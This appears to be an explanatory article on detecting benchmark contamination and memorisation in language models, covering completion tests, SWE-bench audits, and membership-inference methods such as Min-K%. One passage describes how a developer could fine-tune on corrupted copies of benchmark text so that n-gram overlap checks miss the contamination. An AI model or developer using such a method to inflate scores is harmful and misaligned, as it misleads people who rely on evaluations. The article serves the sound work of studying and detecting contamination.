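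The flags on short remainders could still be correct despite this pattern, because a model with a patchy memory of a problem would also find it easier to recite five words than thirty. The AIME problems help settle this, since any flag on an unseen problem is false. At a 60% prefix, the ROUGE-L threshold flagged 2.1% of them across all models, and 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Exact match flagged none at 40% or 60%. At 80%, exact match flagged 8.6% and ROUGE-L 13.1%. On the 2026 problems alone, exact match at 80% still flagged 6.2%, with at least one false positive for every model. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix often leaves only that to complete.

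Wu and colleagues' main result is that Qwen completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of the text. The same setting produced no false positives on the AIME in Anand's audit, but the false-positive rate on MATH-500 could be higher because many of its problems leave only a short remainder to guess. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the same problems exactly and Olmo 3 completed 2.2%, which gives a rough estimate of how often a model can guess the remainder. Guessing at those rates would not explain most of Qwen's 54.6%.

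The audit counts more strongly against one of Tu and colleagues' recommendations, a minimum reporting standard that requires at least one clean test set on which the model shows no sign of completing questions "even at large prefixes". AIME 2026 is as clean as a test set can be for these models, but all seven would fail the requirement with an 80% prefix.

Stock phrases explain only some of these false positives. One such phrase, "Express your answer as a common fraction", appears 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Before running the main experiment, Anand predicted that shared style of this kind would account for at least 30% of the flags on MATH-500. The audit compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. It counted a flag as possibly due to style if the continuation matched its own problem's ending no better than it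 matched the closest few of the other endings. Only 21% of the flags met this criterion. Anand concludes that the ending can usually be inferred from the individual problem, for instance when the last words repeat a quantity that the prefix has already defined.

### Text that was never in the training data

Long remainders are much harder to guess, but models sometimes complete those too without having trained on the exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch and collected the 50-token passages that each could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers deleted any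 stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

For every surviving passage the researchers looked up, they found near-copies in the training data that the filter had missed. Under the strictest filter, the remaining completions were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage by itself.

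The 40% are false positives if exposure means seeing an exact copy, but if close equivalents count, as they should when the concern is an inflated score, most are correct detections that the n-gram search missed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, arguing that Liu and colleagues treat some passages as unseen when the model had in effect seen them.

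Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this gap. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original. A developer could train on a benchmark this way and still truthfully report that an n-gram search found no overlap.

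### Separating recall from good guessing

Anand's simplest fixes are to use prefixes of at most 60%, to prefer exact match to ROUGE-L, and to require at least 15 words in the remainder. At a 60% prefix, the 15-word minimum would exclude 340 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, so a clean result would cover less than a third of the benchmark.

Comparing models allows short problems to stay in the test. If the prefix makes the ending easy to guess, models from other families should complete it too. Anand therefore counts a flag as specific to a model only if that model's ROUGE-L is at least 0.75 and the median for models from other families is below 0.5. At a 60% prefix, this reduced the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% of MATH-500 to 11.4%, and those for Olmo 3 from 8.0% to 1.6%. The Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct figure also varied little with prefix length, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% for the three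 lengths. The smaller Qwen2.5 model had between 3.6% and 6.4%, and none of the other five exceeded 3.4%. Easy endings are unlikely to explain a rate that stays so steady when the number of missing words changes this much.

However, the comparison can miss a famous problem that every model family has memorised. All the families will complete it, so the method will treat the problem as predictable and discard the flag. This could have happened here, since two of the five models compared with Qwen2.5 descend from Qwen2.5-Math and another two are Qwen3 models from the same company. The 11.4% could therefore be an underestimate.

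Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, correct for predictability within a single model. Their example is the prefix "The murder was committed by", which a model might continue with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder. They call a remainder s memorised with its prefix p only if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n,

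where P(s | p) is the probability that the model writes s after p, P(s) is the probability that it writes s after a typical prefix, and m and n are thresholds. To estimate P(s), they put thousands of random prefixes from the training data in front of s and average the results. "John Doe" is fairly likely after many prefixes, so the ratio is low and the sequence doesn't count as memorised.

In tests on two older model families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. To check the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time. The resulting drop in probability had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratio. The method needs token probabilities and a sample of text resembling the training data. They have validated it only on models without post-training, and the threshold n doesn't guarantee a particular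 false-positive rate.

It would also need adapting for benchmarks. Random prefixes from the web are rarely competition problems, so "Find m+n" is very unlikely to follow one, and the ratio would make that ending look specific to its problem. Taking the random prefixes from other competition problems should fix this. That change would not help with endings that are predictable only from their own prefix, which seem to be the majority in MATH-500. For these endings, P(s | p) is high and P(s) is low, as in real memorisation.

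### Matched questions that the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues deal with every source of predictability at once by running the same test on a control set of unseen items that match the suspect ones in source, format and length. Each item gets a score, such as the probability that the model writes the true remainder. For a suspect item with score x and N controls, they calculate

p = (1 + number of controls scoring x or more) / (N + 1),

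and call the item memorised if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

Suppose a tester has 99 new ferry problems and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The *Maren* problem then counts as memorised only if it scores higher than all 99. If the model had never seen it, it would be like any other new ferry problem and equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. The formula also sets a minimum size for the control set. With Anand's 60 AIME problems, p cannot fall below 1/61, so a tester cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below 1.6%. The guarantee applies to each item separately, so a 1% rate across the 500 problems of MATH-500 would produce about five false positives even if the model had seen none of them.

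The researchers tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the rest. When the rest was 10 tokens long, it completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of those it had not, so guessing would account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. When the rest was 50 tokens long, it completed 0.74% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The longer completions made a flag far more reliable, but the test flagged far fewer passages.

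Matched controls also help with more elaborate questioning. An earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence, and treats success as proof of memorisation. It works on a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it also works on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the tested model's training cutoff. The same check would apply to questioning over many turns, which OpenAI used on SWE-bench, because a persistent questioner can lead a model to text it has never seen.

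Good controls are hard to find for many benchmarks. AIME problems differ from MATH-500 problems in style, and nobody can write new items for a set from a one-off source. For these benchmarks, Cooper and colleagues suggest using the closest available text and making a correspondingly weaker claim.

### Missed memorisation

These repairs all reduce false positives, but none makes the test better at finding what a model has stored. Results for the R1-Distill models suggest how much it could miss. DeepSeek made the larger of the two from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Wu and colleagues found completes 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. The R1-Distill version completed 2.6%, and only 1.6% of the problems counted as specific recall after the comparison with other model families.

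If the base model was trained on these problems, the distilled model built from it was exposed to them too, regardless of how much it can recite. Even so, Anand describes the result as consistent with a false negative, not as proof of one. Fine-tuning might have hidden the model's recall of the problems but preserved the gain in score from having seen them, or it might have erased both. Other researchers have shown that post-training can hide signs of contamination, but their experiments didn't cover distillation. Anand also didn't measure whether the distilled models still benefit from having seen the problems.

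Olmo 3 offered a possible check of the completion test against known data. Its developers removed matches with MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, from the later stages of training but not from pre-training. Anand could not search the pre-training data, so searched the data of OLMo 2 and DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text, instead. For 28 problems, a run of 15 words from the middle of the problem appeared in the web text, and the test flagged one of them. For 163 problems, the run appeared in neither source, and the test flagged 16. The test therefore flagged a smaller share of the problems that were more likely to have been in the training data, but with only 28 such problems and substitute data, this is weak evidence about how often the test misses.

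Cooper and colleagues provide firmer evidence that models store more than they reproduce. They measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to overlapping passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author as the control. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel had a higher probability than anything in the control book, after they removed quotations from older texts. But passages covering only 12.3% were likely enough to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and greedy decoding makes only one attempt. They state that a passage below the threshold is not evidence against memorisation, because another prompt or scoring method might reveal it.

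The format of the prompt also affects the result. Wu and colleagues mostly gave the models raw text. When they put the same 60% prefixes in Qwen's chat template, which marks where a user's message begins and ends, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly, down from 53.6%. Its score on complete questions also fell, from 72.2% to 50.6%, so some of the drop is unrelated to recall. Outsiders can usually prompt closed models only through a chat format, where the model may treat a partial question as a request for help instead of text to continue.

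*KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, asked three frontier models to complete its longer questions from the first 35% of each, with and without the name and year of the exam. It found little faithful reconstruction and concluded that there was no strong evidence that simple memorisation explained the scores. However, it also reported that the models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. A model that doesn't try to recite a question won't reproduce it, even if it has memorised it.

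## Looking for memorised bug fixes in SWE-bench

Memorisation in frontier models is best documented on SWE-bench. The benchmark's reference answers are code, so a tester can look for more than memorised question wording. The file a model selects, or its use of a function name it could not have worked out from the task, may also be evidence that it has memorised the original fix.

The tasks come from 12 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Bug reports there are called issues. After the model writes its own patch, a program runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the problem. The second set passed on the old code and must still pass. The model sees neither the tests nor the gold patch.

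In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, with three engineers on each task. The 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

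In about 49 of the 82, the tests require details that the issue doesn't mention. For one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name will fail. In about 26 others, the tests check behaviour outside the issue. One fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three bugs, but the task describes only one.

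These flaws can accidentally reveal memorisation, because a model that remembers the original fix is much more likely to pass the flawed tests than one that knows only the issue and the old code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was the Django task with the unmentioned parameter `edit_only`. The model recalled the parameter from Django's later history, reasoned that the code it had been given might be older, and decided to add the parameter because it expected hidden tests to check for the new behaviour.

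### Naming the faulty file

A programmer fixing a bug in a project with hundreds of source files first has to find the right one. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten OpenAI and Anthropic models could do this with almost none of the information a programmer would use. The models were given the project's name and the text of the issue, but no code or list of files, and had to give the path of one file that needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched a file in the gold patch.

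A correct answer doesn't prove that a model remembers the fix. Someone who knows Django well could guess `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` from a complaint about `ModelBackend.authenticate()`. The researchers therefore ran the same test on 200 SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, on 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and on 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

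| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Other SWE-bench tasks | Newer issues, same projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 69 | 59 | 55 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 73 | 71 | 56 | 56 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 71 | 67 | 55 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 57 | 43 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 59 | 44 | 47 |

The researchers give 53% as the upper limit for the other projects, but their chart labels, which the table follows, go up to 56%. About a quarter of the issues contain a file path or an import statement that could give the answer away. Without those issues, o3 scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects, so the gap remained.

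Liang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to memory of particular tasks and part to general familiarity with the 12 projects. Their figures give little support to the second explanation. A model that knew Django well should do well on newer Django issues, but every model did about as badly on newer issues from the 12 projects as on issues from elsewhere. The most likely reason for the gap is that the models saw the older issues and their fixes in training. However, some newer issues may concern files that didn't exist when the models were trained. OpenAI's engineers also chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. This could explain why scores on Verified are slightly higher than on the rest of SWE-bench, but not why both are so far above scores on the newer issues.

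In a follow-up study, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) reported a much larger gap. They gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet only the issue text and asked for all the files that a fix would need to change. The models named every edited file in 63–65% of Verified tasks, but in only 8–19% of tasks from two other benchmarks, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench.

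Much of that difference is probably due to the size of the fixes. The table compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on Verified with those on the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025.

| What the model received | What counted as success | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Every edited file | 65% | 17% |
| Issue only | At least one edited file | 73% | 35% |
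| Issue and list of files | Every edited file | 76% | 43% |
| Issue and list of files | At least one edited file | 84% | 87% |

When given a list of the project's files, the model found at least one correct file slightly more often on SWE-rebench than on Verified, but it found every correct file far less often. The simplest explanation is that the SWE-rebench fixes involve more files. Finding at least one correct file is therefore the fairer measure, and on that measure the success rates without the list differ by about a factor of two.

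The list removed this gap entirely, so for these tasks the model's advantage on Verified seems to have come mostly from knowing which files the projects contain. That knowledge would add little to a model's score on SWE-bench as it is normally run, because the model can look through the files itself. The other comparison sets are less clear, since even with the list, the model scored 10 to 15 points lower on them than on Verified.

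Liang and colleagues also tested whether models had memorised the code. They deleted every function that the gold patch changes, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the missing functions. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token runs in Claude 4 Opus's functions also appeared in the repaired code, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. The models had clearly seen the older code. But a fix often changes only a few lines of a function, so much of this overlap must be with code that existed before the fix, which a model can read when attempting the normal task.

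In their remaining test, the researchers gave the models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so it's unclear how many of these matches were easy guesses, which also affect completion tests on exam questions.

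### Fifteen turns of questioning

OpenAI ran a more aggressive check in February 2026. For every Verified task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to question each of three models and draw out what it had memorised. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It could vary its question, the background instructions to the other model, and the prefill, which is the start of a reply that the other model then continues. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".

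GPT-5 had the answers when it questioned the models, so it could have given them away by accident. OpenAI had another judge check each strong case to make sure that GPT-5 had not leaked too much. OpenAI staff then read the strong cases it published, one for each model.

The case for GPT-5.2 concerns a Django task about unnecessary database queries when a login attempt has no username. GPT-5 gave the task's identifier and part of the issue's title, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and asked for the full sentence and the code change. GPT-5.2 correctly supplied the missing words, `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, and named the right file. It then proposed that the function stop early `if username is None or password is None`, which is exactly the condition the gold patch adds. The question didn't mention passwords, so the password check is the strongest evidence of memorisation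 here, though a careful programmer might have added it anyway.

GPT-5.2 put the gold patch's condition in the wrong place, although OpenAI describes the reply as the exact gold patch. Some websites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and Django has a step that looks up this identifier. The gold patch checks for a missing username after that step, but GPT-5.2's version checks before it, so it would reject everyone who logs in with such an identifier. The model seems to have memorised the condition but not its position, and it labelled its code as approximate.

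The evidence of memorisation is stronger for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5's prompt included only the identifier of another Django task, which consists of the project's name and a number, and called for the task's text and the gold patch. Gemini's reply described a bug in which Django's username check wrongly accepted a line break at the end of a name. It included the correct repair, replacing `$` with `\Z` in two patterns, and the correct line numbers. The identifier contains nothing about usernames, so neither a leak nor a good guess can explain the reply.

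The evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 had memorised a bug fix is weaker than OpenAI suggests. When GPT-5 asked about a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code almost perfectly. But the gold patch deletes those lines, which belong to the old code that any model receives with the task. GPT-5's question had also already stated what the fix was meant to stop. The reply shows that Opus had memorised a passage of Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix.

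OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. The published cases support this well for Gemini 3 Flash and fairly well for GPT-5.2, whose reasoning about `edit_only` is separate evidence. OpenAI didn't publish the number of strong cases, so nobody else can tell whether these models remember 5 or 300 of the 500 tasks. It also reported no control trial on bugs fixed after the models' training cutoffs.

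The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which OpenAI used the same procedure. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. If GPT-5 had been routinely leaking answers, it should have done so on Pro too. But Pro's fixes are longer, so they are harder to reproduce in full.

The questioning also doesn't measure how much memorisation affects scores. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks that were in their training data, because training gave them details that the issue leaves out. The `edit_only` case shows how this can happen, but OpenAI doesn't compare success rates on memorised and unmemorised tasks.

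### Checking the patches themselves

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had filtered its training data, but still saw signs of memorisation in Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the gold patch at the end.

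To find such cases, Anthropic examined the patches that the models had written during the benchmark. A Claude model, acting as auditor, compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised the gold patch. Verbatim code raised the probability if there were other reasonable ways to write the solution, and so did a distinctive comment that matched the original. Anthropic told the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program separately flagged patches that copied a substantial amount of comment text.

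Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks, dropping a task for every model if any attempt by any model exceeded the threshold. This rule counts somewhat against Mythos Preview, since it also removes tasks that only the older models may have memorised. The threshold is arbitrary, so Anthropic repeated the calculation across the whole range. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead on all three benchmarks at every threshold, apart from random swings once fewer than about 30 tasks were left. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

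Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement. This conclusion covers only the difference between the models' scores. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both remembered the same 50 fixes, both scores would be too high and the difference would be unaffected. The significance of the 3.5-point reduction also depends on the benchmark. The full lead was 24.4 points on Pro, 13.1 on Verified and 9.5 on Multilingual, so 3.5 points could be a seventh of the lead or more than a third. Anthropic doesn't give the reduction for each benchmark.

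### Whether a lasting lead rules out recall

The filter can remove a memorised task only if the auditor flags it, and the auditor looks for similar text. A model that has memorised the need for `edit_only` can write the rest of the patch differently, which leaves little similar text to find. In very short fixes, similar text is weak evidence of memorisation. A model that has memorised the username repair will write `\Z`, but so will a competent programmer who works it out. Anthropic told the auditor to disregard this kind of similarity, which prevents false positives but also means the auditor will miss real recall on tasks with one obvious solution.

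An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an older model solves 400 of 500 tasks, and a newer one solves the same 400 and 70 more from memory. The auditor identifies only 21 of those 70 as memorised, and wrongly flags 34 of the tasks that both models solved without relying on memory.

| | All tasks | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 445 |
| Older model solves | 400 (80%) | 366 (82%) |
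| Newer model solves | 470 (94%) | 415 (93%) |
| Lead | 14 points | 11 points |

The filter removes 11% of the tasks and reduces the lead by three points. Both figures are within the ranges that Anthropic reported at a threshold of 0.7, even though the newer model's entire lead in this example comes from memory. The result at 0.7 therefore means little without knowing how often the auditor recognises a memorised patch, which Anthropic did not publish. The example doesn't show that Mythos Preview's lead came from memory. Results across the full range of thresholds are better evidence, because a memorised lead should shrink a lot at strict thresholds if the auditor is even moderately good at recognising memorised patches. It would not if the auditor mostly responded to something else, such as the length of the patch.

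A critic, kmdupr33, tried to demonstrate the problem with *anthropic-error*, a short simulation program posted online. In it, Mythos's whole 10-point lead comes from memorisation, and the auditor tends to give the memorised tasks higher probabilities. The lead barely changes after filtering. But the program filters each model's tasks using only that model's own probabilities, whereas Anthropic dropped a flagged task for all models. With Anthropic's rule and the same invented numbers, the lead at a threshold of 0.7 falls from 10 points to about 4.5. Anthropic's procedure would have revealed most of the memorisation in this simulation, so the objection holds only for an auditor weaker than the simulated one.

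Filtering also changes the difficulty of the benchmark. As Anthropic relaxed the threshold and flagged tasks returned, Mythos Preview's success rate stayed roughly level while those of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell, so the flagged tasks were harder for the older models. Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. It is equally consistent with Mythos Preview being a better programmer and its correct solutions to hard problems sometimes resembling the human ones. The invented example produces the same pattern, so the curves don't show which explanation is right.

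The flawed tests provide independent evidence about Verified. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate points out that OpenAI found 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, which suggests a fair maximum of about 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 tasks. Even if all of those were flawed, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. According to a table compiled by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 reached 95.5% in June, which raises the minimum to about 59.

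A model can pass a flawed task without having memorised the fix. A strong model might guess `get_annotation` from the way Pylint's programmers name other functions, or notice the neighbouring SymPy bugs and fix them too. OpenAI accepts that some models might come up with the right name. But it is hard to explain so many successes by good guesses alone, especially since GPT-5.2 had already used remembered details on such tasks. A list of the flawed tasks each model passed, along with the model's reasoning on each, would show more about memorisation than the overall score.

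The same post raises a doubt about the auditor. pointestimate measured Anthropic's chart and estimated that the median task had a memorisation probability of 42% on Pro and 35% on Verified, although OpenAI had found Pro to be much cleaner. Either Mythos Preview's training data contained more of Pro than expected, or the auditor's probabilities are unreliable. The figures may be inflated because the filter uses the highest probability from any model for each task, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Anthropic's chart also appears to give Mythos Preview 84.8% on Pro before any filtering, while the table of results gives 77.8%, and this difference is unexplained.

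Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview improved on internal coding benchmarks that appear in no training data. If so, this is better evidence than the filter, since a model can't recall a task it never saw. But Anthropic gives no scores for these benchmarks in its discussion of memorisation, so outsiders can't compare the size of the gains. Other public benchmarks suggest a real but smaller improvement. By pointestimate's estimate, Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead of the general trend in AI capabilities, about three months ahead on Pro and ten months ahead on Verified. The long plateau in Verified scores before Mythos Preview accounts for much of that ten-month lead, but memorisation would also make one benchmark stand out this far from the rest.

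The evidence makes Anthropic's conclusion more credible for Pro than for Verified. Recall would have to account for about 178 additional solved tasks to explain Mythos Preview's whole lead over Opus 4.6 on Pro, and OpenAI had found little recall there in earlier models. Mythos Preview is very likely better at programming than Opus 4.6, but a substantial part of its 13-point lead on Verified could still come from remembered details.

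### SWE-bench Pro and after

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built Pro from actively maintained projects, and its tasks require larger changes, often across several files. Scale AI took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences require anyone distributing modified versions to share them on the same terms. These licences give AI developers a reason to leave the code out of their training data, although anyone can still download it.

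OpenAI withdrew the recommendation within the year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it reports a new audit. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to each project's code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. From this audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

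Many of the faults were the same as in Verified, with tests that demand unstated details or descriptions that omit requirements. Some descriptions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which raises scores. The agents found this last fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4%.

The argument about a fair maximum also applies to Pro, though less strongly. A model that scores 80.3% has solved about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that check too little can account for about 30 of these. The other 26 or more could come from good guesses, memorised fixes or mistakes in the audit. OpenAI's account of the audit includes no new check for memorisation.

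Anthropic dropped Verified from its results for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 but kept Pro, with a score of 81.2%. The system card's SWE-bench section gives the scores and a short description of each version. Anthropic mentions no patch auditor or filtered scores there, so a reader can't tell how the 81.2% would change without suspicious tasks. The card also includes DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, on which Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. Anthropic's staff read its failed attempts and found that some were valid solutions, which had failed because the hidden tests often fit only one reference solution.

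## Tests based on the probabilities a model gives to text

A model can retain a text too weakly to recite it, as Llama 3.1 70B did with much of *The Da Vinci Code*. Testers use token probabilities to try to detect this weaker memorisation. They give the model the full text of a benchmark item and record the probability it assigns to each token, without asking it to generate any text.

### Loss and Min-K%

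The basic measure is the loss. For a text x of N tokens,

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. A low loss means that the model finds the text easy to predict. Pre-training works by lowering this number. If a batch contained only x, one small training step would change its loss by roughly

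ΔL(x) ≈ −η ‖∇L(x)‖².

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇L(x) is the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to each weight. The step lowers the loss on x, and the reduction is largest for text that the weights can easily be adjusted to fit. Training on further copies of x lowers the loss again, while training on other text can partly undo the reduction.

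The simplest test flags an item if its loss is below a threshold. This is a form of membership inference, deciding from a model's behaviour or internals whether a text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members and the rest non-members. A plain threshold can flag non-members, because any competent model gives a low loss to a predictable sentence such as "The train leaves the station at nine o'clock", whether or not it trained on that sentence.

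Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe three ways to correct for predictable text:

- Subtract the loss that a second model gives to the same text: L(x; M) − L(x; M_ref).
- Divide the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression: L(x) / zlib(x).
- Subtract the average loss on n slightly altered copies: L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ⱼ).

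Min-K% deals with predictable text by ignoring the easy tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and that training on the text makes those words less surprising. They average the log-probability over only the least likely k% of tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S,

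where S is the set of least likely tokens. A value closer to zero suggests exposure. They found that k = 20 worked best.

The table applies this to the start of the ferry question, with invented probabilities and each word treated as one token.

| Token | Model that never saw the question | Model that trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Maren | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
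| leaves | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Port | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ellery | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9:40 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| and | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| crosses | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **Loss** | 3.71 | 2.50 |
| **Min-20%** | −8.06 | −4.26 |

With ten tokens and k = 20, Min-K% uses two tokens. For the first model they are "Ellery" and "Maren", and the average of log 0.0002 and log 0.0005 is −8.06. For the second they are "ferry" and "Maren". The two models differ by 3.8 on Min-20% but only by 1.2 on the loss, because the loss also averages in words such as "at" and "and", on which the models differ little.

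Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen text from the model's training data as more likely to be in that data than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages that Shi and colleagues built to evaluate such tests, Min-K% averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the next best method.

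"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" also tested Min-K% on benchmark questions, by further training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 27 million tokens of text with 200 questions from each of four benchmarks mixed in. Min-K% separated these questions from withheld ones with an average AUC of 0.86, barely better than the 0.84 for plain loss. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the AUC on one benchmark from 0.91 to 0.64. The model was also trained on the questions at the very end, in a tiny dataset, which makes them much easier to detect than questions scattered through trillions of tokens.

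### Dates mistaken for memorisation

The early results on WikiMIA turned out to mean very little, because its members and non-members differ in much more than whether the model saw them. The members are articles about events from before 2017, and the non-members are about events from 2023 onwards.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building classifiers that never query the model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, checking whether a passage mentions a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members. A classifier based on which words appear in the passage identified 94.7%. The best published method that used the model identified 43.2%.

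They beat the published results on all eight evaluation sets examined, including some whose makers had tried to remove such differences. In one set of scientific papers, the members came from February 2023 and the non-members from March, yet the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from the template for a computer vision conference.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found the same fault by replacing WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia passages that the tested models had not trained on. Min-K% still separated these older passages from the post-2023 ones with an AUC of 0.7, so it was labelling unseen text as seen because of its age.

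Most of the signal disappears once the two groups match. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. For the largest model, the AUC on the whole Pile ranged from 0.511 to 0.558. Of the seven sources they tried, only code from GitHub gave an AUC above 0.6.

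They give two main reasons. The models saw most of their very large training set only about once, which leaves little trace of any one passage. Seen and unseen text also overlap, since about a third of the seven-word runs in the unseen Wikipedia passages appeared somewhere in the training data. Changing a few tokens in a passage the model had seen also made the tests classify it as unseen. This is a serious weakness for finding leaked benchmark questions, because websites often reproduce them with small changes.

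These results left open whether better methods would succeed. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger method that needs far more computation. For each text, it compares the suspect model's loss with the losses of many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. They trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion weights each. Under ordinary conditions, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699. This suggests that weak methods only partly explain the earlier poor results.

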